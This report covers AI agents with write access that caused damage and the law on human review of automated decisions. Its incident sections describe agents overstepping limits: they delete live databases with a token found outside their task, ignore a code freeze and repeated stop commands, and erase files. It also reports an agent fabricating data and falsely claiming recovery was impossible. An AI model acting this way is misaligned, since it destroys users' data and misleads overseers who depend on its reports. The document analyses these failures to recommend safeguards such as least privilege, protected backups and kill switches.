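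A reviewer who reads the policy or phones the plumber may find the shared misunderstanding. If it causes 50 errors among 10,000 claims, the random sample of 299 claims, which costs $5,980, has a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If a reviewer recognises the mistake and a manager corrects both sets of instructions, the insurer saves $10,000 in every later month.

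## Damage by unattended agents with write access

An agent with write access can change or delete records. Its errors can build up over many steps, but it can also do serious damage with a single command. Most published cases come from software companies, and the accounts come mainly from the people who lost data and the vendors whose products they used. There seem to be no published independent investigations of the incidents described here.

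### The PocketOS database

According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's systems. When some login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

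The agent needed a token to do this, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API, its interface for programs, required no confirmation.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The accountancy body ICAEW says Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data, though Crane's account doesn't mention this. The deletion took nine seconds, so he had almost no chance to intervene even if he was watching.

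The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On the Monday, he confirmed that the lost data had been recovered (Euronews, 2026).

Railway's account, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the deletion itself but differs on two points:

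| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token gave full access, and customers could not narrow it | Customers could limit a token to a workspace or project, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Railway stored them in the same volume, so the deletion destroyed them too | The backups only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies offsite in case of disaster |

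On the first point, Railway concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required. The recovery supports Railway on the second point, since the data must have survived somewhere. But Crane couldn't reach the surviving copies, and after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it said it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The main rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but the agent had used Railway's API, so the rule as worded did not cover the deletion.

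Before the incident, users could restore a volume for 48 hours after deleting it through Railway's website, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and to the deletion of backups.

### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code. He had announced a freeze on changes and told the agent to show him every proposed change first. The agent then deleted the live database, which held data on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025).

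The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the database. If Replit had let Lemkin suspend that access, or had required his approval for each change to live data, the agent could not have deleted anything without his consent. Tom's Hardware reports that he discovered the loss on the ninth day of the project.

Lemkin also said that the agent fabricated reports and user data and claimed recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025). He appears to have believed this claim, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post. After an incident like this, a firm should get its information about the damage from the vendor or its own logs, not from the agent.

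Replit's chief executive apologised. The company introduced fixes, including separate databases and safer rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. If the agent works on a development database with no connection to the live one, a wrong command can destroy only test data.

### The lost instruction in the OpenClaw case

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used the open-source agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting and archiving emails without showing her a plan.

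According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the software shortened the earlier conversation, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but told people on X that she might have missed something. The lost instruction is therefore the most likely cause, though this is unproven.

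She told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it continued, according to screenshots described by Willison (2026). She had to end the process on the computer running it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails, TechBriefly (2026) reports. Email services usually keep deleted messages for a while, so she may have been able to restore them.

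Her messages failed because they relied on the model to read and obey them. A dependable stop control has to act on the software around the model, for example by cancelling the agent's login. If the imaginary insurer's reviewers could stop the agent only by writing to it, they might face the same delay while it kept sending payments.

The weeks of testing also could not have revealed this problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The insurer should test its agent on files as long as the longest it will handle.

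Afterwards, the agent saved a rule in its memory against making bulk changes to email without approval. Storing it there may help the rule survive the next compaction, but the agent could still ignore it. With read-only access to the inbox, the agent could have made suggestions but not deleted anything.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to a system that lets customers examine their cloud costs. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

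Employees told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. AWS advises its own customers that high-risk or irreversible actions should wait for a person.

Amazon rejects the newspaper's explanation and attributes the interruption to user error, saying a misconfigured role gave the engineer more access than intended. It says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools.

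Amazon is right that the permissions mattered. With correct permissions, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, and an engineer with the wrong ones could have made the same mistake by hand. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible, not the decision to delete a live environment. In its replies, Amazon did not directly dispute the sources' account of that decision. It is unclear whether an engineer would have made the same one. Amazon sells Kiro and has published no error rates to support its comparison, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous and some employees were sceptical of the company's push to use AI tools.

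The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident. Three employees said it involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents resulted from user error and that the earlier one did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the earlier incident disrupted only an internal system.

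Amazon's remedies included staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Peer review adds a human approval step, which makes sense whichever explanation is correct.

### Cases from the second half of 2026

Later reports describe similar accidents but rest on less evidence. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reportedly mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, 2026). In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a television programme's finished season weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

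A case from September is more detailed, but its only source is a Reddit post that has since been deleted. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer asked Claude Code to repair a collection of software, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. Ten of the 11 jobs went well. In the last, the agent wrote a script to clear out an old test copy. That copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the developer's working files.

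The script followed some of these links and removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live. The agent reported the mistake itself, but the quick discovery did not help because the script had also destroyed the stored history that could have restored the files, and the developer had no backup elsewhere.

The agent may well have intended to obey the instruction, since the script included an incomplete safeguard against following such links. A clearer prompt would probably have made no difference. If the agent's account had been able to read the originals but not delete them, the faulty script would have failed with an error.

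None of these accidents happened at a bank or insurer, and there seems to be no published case of an agent deleting a financial firm's records. That may be because financial firms have tighter controls, give fewer agents write access, or are reluctant to report such losses. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such damage. Calculating an accident rate would also require the number of agents in use.

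### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is that people and programs should have only the access their tasks require. The PocketOS agent was working on a test system and did not need to delete a live database. Yue's agent needed only to read her email. At Amazon, an agent inherited the permissions of an engineer who already had too many.

The imaginary insurer's agent has to read policies and documents, record a decision on a claim and request a payment. It never needs to delete a claim or change a policy, but a claims handler's login would probably let it do both. The insurer should give the agent its own account, limited to the actions it needs on live claims, and a different account for testing.

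The limits also have to cover credentials the agent can find. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it. An agent that can search a computer can use any password stored there, so the insurer should run it on a machine that holds no other logins.

An agent with narrow access will sometimes lack a permission it needs and have to stop. Suppose this sends 50 more claims a month to reviewers, at a cost of $1,000. Whether narrow access is worth that cost depends partly on how much the insurer would lose if the agent deleted its claims records, and therefore on how well those records are backed up.

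### Undo periods and protected backups

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, and teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code with Terraform to update a website. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the software to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The agent then ran a command that destroyed the live systems, including a database with two and a half years of coursework.

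The command also deleted the automated snapshots that Grigorev relied on as backups. He paid for faster support, and AWS staff helped him restore the database in about 24 hours (Grigorev, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*). Tom's Hardware reports that he later added deletion protection and planned regular tests of restoring the database.

A protected backup cannot be deleted with the agent's credentials. A copy in the same account may protect against a broken disk, but an agent with access to the whole account can delete it. The pension fund UniSuper had a similar problem, though no AI agent was involved, when Google Cloud deleted its systems even though they were replicated across regions. The fund had kept backups elsewhere, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*.

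Suppose the insurer's agent deletes all its claims records, and rebuilding each one that is missing from the latest usable backup costs $20.

| Latest usable backup | Claims to rebuild | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three months old | 30,000 | $600,000 |
| One day old | About 330 | About $6,700 |

The extra $1,000 a month for narrow access is worthwhile if it prevents one such loss every 50 years with the old backup, or one about every seven months with the daily backup. But a backup cannot retrieve a payment or a letter that has been sent, so the insurer still needs to limit the agent's access to payments and letters.

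An undo period such as Railway's 48 hours does not add to reviewers' workload, because nobody has to approve each deletion. It works only if somebody notices a mistaken deletion before the period ends. If the insurer's agent deleted records at 5 pm on a Friday, the period would end at 5 pm on Sunday, before the reviewers returned. An unattended workflow therefore needs a longer undo period or an alarm that reaches someone at the weekend. The agent must also be unable to shorten the period or delete the records permanently.

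Crane wants vendors to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests a text message, an email or typing the volume's name. But an agent could type the name, and one with access to the inbox could answer the email, so the confirmation has to go through a channel the agent can't use.

### Tighter controls at US banks

Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their agents in November 2026. They were reacting to security incidents earlier that year in which experimental AI models gained access to other organisations' systems. No bank had suffered such an incident, but several set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

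Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and some measures have more support than others:

| Measure | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Limit what agents can access, including by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Review "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent and identify processes it started | Four |
| Strengthen the separation of agents from passwords, activity records and security controls | Three |
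| Restrict agents' credentials and isolate test systems from live ones | Two |
| Limit how long agents can keep working | One |
| Limit how much work an agent can do | One |
| Test backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial crime checks | One |

Most of these measures address weaknesses exposed by the earlier accidents. Isolated test systems would have protected PocketOS, and a kill switch would have let Yue stop the agent without going to her computer. Storing activity records where an agent can't change them preserves the evidence of what it did. One source said banks also need to record whether a person approved each action.

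A limit on running time would help less. It could stop an agent that makes mistakes for hours, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A limit on the amount of work is more useful against fast damage. At the speed of the script that deleted the developer's files, an agent could erase a year of the insurer's claims in under four minutes. A limit of 100 changed records an hour would stop it almost immediately. The insurer would have to raise this limit after a storm, as it would the limit on payments.

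The report does not link particular measures to named banks, and it is too early to know how well the measures work. The banks had also been blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. These agents are a separate problem because a customer may have given one her password. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money this way.

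The backup processes matter because a bank may hesitate to use a kill switch if nobody can do the agent's work. If the insurer turned off its agent for five working days, about 2,180 of 2,500 claims would have to wait, and reviewers would need to recheck any claims the agent might have decided wrongly before the shutdown. The insurer could arrange temporary help in advance and decide which claims reviewers should take first, such as those where water is still spreading under a floor.

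## What the law requires of the person who decides

An agent can prepare a decision that an employee approves with one click. Several laws reserve certain decisions for people, or give customers extra rights when software decides alone, so it matters whether approving a decision this way counts as making it. Most of these laws require a person to take part, but few specify how much that person has to do.

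One way to compare these legal requirements is to ask whether a firm could comply by employing a reviewer who accepts every proposal the software makes, including proposals to refuse a claim.

### Cigna's batch refusals

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) for more than a decade. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in a 2023 investigation that drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for each illness. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for refusal, and a company doctor signs the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

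According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the imaginary insurer's 15 minutes per review, the same claims would have taken 75,000 hours, which is about 234 people working full time for those two months.

Refusing a claim in the usual way, after a nurse and a doctor had looked at it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna therefore used to pay many small claims without checking them, which is consistent with the escalation formula when a review costs more than an error. PxDx made it cheap to refuse claims as well as to pay them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and expected this to lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid. That would save about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $135 per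 refusal. No doctor would read the file under either policy, but the patient would now bear the cost of a mistake instead of Cigna.

Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

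Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It says that PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests, that the review happens after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). It also says that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). Software that compares claims with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but whether the doctor really decides doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is.

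### What the court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The main ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), decided only whether the case could continue. At that stage a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

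Cigna promised in its plan documents that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. It argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, which he said would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that it conflicted with the plan's plain language.

The judge also let the plaintiffs proceed under a California law that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

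Part of the order favours Cigna. The judge found that three plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna supplied evidence that their claims had never gone through the system and the plaintiffs offered none to the contrary. He also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits.

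By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The parties' proposed timetable gives Cigna until January 2027 to respond. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. There is a parallel case in Connecticut, but neither court seems to have made a finding on how Cigna's doctors worked.

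### UnitedHealth's predictions of how long patients need care

UnitedHealth faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The tool compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

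The plaintiffs allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes the tool's developer, says it does not use the tool to decide coverage. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Optum describes the tool as a guide that helps it tell families and providers what care a patient may need, and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

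A guide can still determine the result if the firm penalises staff for departing from it. The health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. An employee who gave such a patient one extra day would miss the goal if it applied to each patient. If it applied to an average, she would have to shorten other stays to compensate.

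The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed nH Predict refusals were reversed, which is the source of the often-quoted "90 per cent error rate", but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. As in Michigan, that suggests a serious problem but doesn't show the error rate among the other 9,980 refusals.

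On 13 February 2025, a federal judge allowed some of the claims to proceed (Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The surviving claims rest on the insurer's contract with its members, which said that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions. Like the Cigna case, this one depends partly on what the insurer promised. The imaginary insurer could create the same obligation if its policy booklet said that a claims handler decides every refusal.

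In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some or all of the documents the plaintiffs had requested in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents may show how often staff departed from the tool's projections. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and for seeking a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). No trial has yet tested the allegation that software overrode doctors.

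Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run form of the federal insurance for older people. Under binding federal rules, a physician or another suitable health professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. The agency that runs Medicare added in guidance from February 2024, after Lokken's case, that a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end care on that prediction alone. A reviewer who always ended care on the predicted day, without considering the patient, would not meet that standard.

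### State laws on medical refusals

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, extends the state law that the judge relied on in the Cigna case. It applies to the health plans and insurers that the state regulates. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers can still let software approve care without a person's involvement.

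A doctor would break this rule if she signed refusals without opening the files. If she opened every file, she might comply even if she always agreed with the software, because the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require her to form a view before seeing the software's proposal. She can also be the insurer's employee, and the rule doesn't prevent the insurer from judging her on speed.

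Without a minimum review time, practice can vary widely. If the imaginary insurer sold health cover, its two reviewers could sign 9,600 decisions a month at two minutes each, or 1,280 at 15 minutes each. A court could easily conclude that 1.2 seconds is too short to consider a patient's history. Two minutes would be harder to judge, since it may be enough for a simple claim.

Other states use different wording. Texas prohibits the firms that review medical necessity from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Nebraska prohibits them only from making an algorithm the sole basis for a refusal, so a reviewer who adds a signature could more easily claim to comply. Arizona goes furthest on independence. Its HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely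 on recommendations from any other source.

Older laws may also cover the problem. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that state law already requires doctors to be objective and flexible in each case, and that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description of PxDx and did not find that Cigna had broken the law.

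States generally cannot apply these laws to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and federal rules largely displace state law for Medicare Advantage. The laws also concern medical necessity, so they would not apply to the imaginary insurer's phone and floor claims.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is binding law and covers many more kinds of decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal to pay an insurance claim probably qualifies, because it concerns what the insurer owes under a contract.

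The article makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the firm must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A European insurer might therefore be able to let an agent refuse claims on its own if a person would reconsider any refusal on request, though the Michigan and Cigna cases suggest that few people would ask.

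Much depends on what "solely" means, as it does in the CFPB's order that barred Bank of America from refusing fraud reports solely because of a filter. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if human involvement is only token, as when an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, but authorities use them when they apply the law.

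Britain has since made a similar idea binding law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it.

A score can also count as a decision before any person sees it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends it to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and the agency gave her only a general explanation. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. According to the German court that heard her case, banks almost always refused consumers' loan applications when the score was low.

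In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the bank could say that a person had decided and usually couldn't explain the score, while the credit agency could explain it but would have no duty to. The ruling is binding, but it doesn't specify how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the rule to apply.

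Suppose the imaginary insurer buys fraud scores from a vendor, and its reviewers refuse 98 of every 100 claims with high scores. By the same reasoning, the vendor's score could count as the decision, even though a reviewer signs each letter. If the reviewers phoned the policyholders first and then refused only 60 of the 100, it would be much easier to argue that the reviewers were making the decisions.

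### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is also binding and sets stricter duties for uses that the EU considers high-risk. In finance, these uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The high-risk list also includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so a European version of Michigan's system could be high-risk.

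The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include claims handling by a private insurer, or home, motor or phone insurance. The imaginary insurer could therefore run its agent in the EU without meeting the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems, though the GDPR would still apply.

Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

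- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that a firm using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

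Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. Both are more concerned with what overseers are able to do than with what they actually do. A bank could train a loan officer, warn her about automation bias and give her an override button, and she could still approve 1,000 proposals in a row. If many of those proposals contained errors, it would be hard to call her oversight effective. But the articles don't say what share of errors she must catch, so the bank might still comply on paper.

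These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit and insurance, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a European bank that uses AI to score borrowers has to comply with the GDPR and banking rules, but not with Article 14.

### Financial supervisors on agents

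The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, has addressed agents more directly. It proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. According to The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, they call for controls in proportion to a firm's risk exposure and to the scale and nature of its AI use. A separate document, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework, explains in more detail how firms can authorise and record an agent's actions while it works, and escalate them for human review. Neither document is binding in the way a law is, but the authority can consider a firm's practice when it assesses the firm.

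In the Business Times opinion piece, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that banks should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls, and that the industry needs evidence on where intervention catches material problems. This is his proposal, not a requirement of the authority. Under guidance on authorising and recording actions, a firm could keep a perfect log of a reviewer who approves everything, but the log would help only if somebody used it to check her work.

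FINRA, the US broker regulator, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human validation and approval, or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their many steps can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop and how to track and restrict agents' actions. As guidance, the report creates no new legal duties, and it sets no standard for how well the person must review those actions. By contrast, the market access rule requires brokers to block certain orders automatically, so compliance doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

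British supervisors have mostly applied existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has described AI that can "coordinate and transact", according to TechRadar's *Financial Services' next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*. The authority's binding rules on operational resilience require firms to map their important services and identify weaknesses. These rules would cover an agent that fails and halts claims payments, but they don't define an adequate human decision.

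In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee warned that the UK's "wait-and-see" approach could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It called for clearer guidance on consumer protection and senior managers' responsibilities. These recommendations are proposals, not requirements from a supervisor.

The TechRadar article, by an executive at UiPath, points out that a senior manager may be responsible for an outcome without having the evidence to understand it. It also reports that 48 per cent of UK financial services executives say their firms use agents, and that more than a quarter report limited or no controls for complying with laws and regulations. UiPath sells software for monitoring such workflows, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these problems.

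### Proving that a reviewer decided

The answers depend mainly on whether a text requires the reviewer to think about the case, or only requires the firm to have one.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Could a reviewer who approves everything satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Binding law | Only if she considers each patient's records first |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Binding law | Only if she reaches each decision independently |
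| Nebraska's rule against an algorithm as the sole basis | Binding law | Possibly, if she can point to another reason for each refusal |
| GDPR Article 22 | Binding law, with non-binding guidelines | Not if she has no actual influence on the result |
| AI Act Article 14 | Binding law, but the duties apply from December 2027 | Possibly, if she is able to override the system |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Guidance | Possibly, if the firm authorises and records each action |
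| FINRA's 2026 report | Guidance | Yes, since it sets no standard of review |
| Treasury Committee's recommendations | Proposal | Nothing to satisfy yet |

An unbroken run of approvals is more suspicious when the agent's error rate is higher. Suppose a supervisor at the imaginary insurer approves 200 payments in a row. If the agent is wrong on 3 per cent of payments, the chance that all 200 were correct is about 0.2 per cent, so she has almost certainly missed an error. If the agent is wrong on only one payment in 1,000, the chance is 82 per cent, and the run is little evidence either way.

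The insurer would therefore need other evidence that its reviewers make a difference. Its records could show which documents each reviewer opened, how long she took, whom she phoned and why she agreed. The insurer could also plant errors in proposals to test whether she notices them. Written reasons are weaker evidence if the agent drafts them, since she can approve them and the proposal with one click.

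The metrics a firm uses to manage reviewers can become evidence against it. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and ProPublica used those figures to report how many claims individual doctors had refused. If the insurer counted only completed reviews, its records would support a policyholder who argued that nobody had considered her case.
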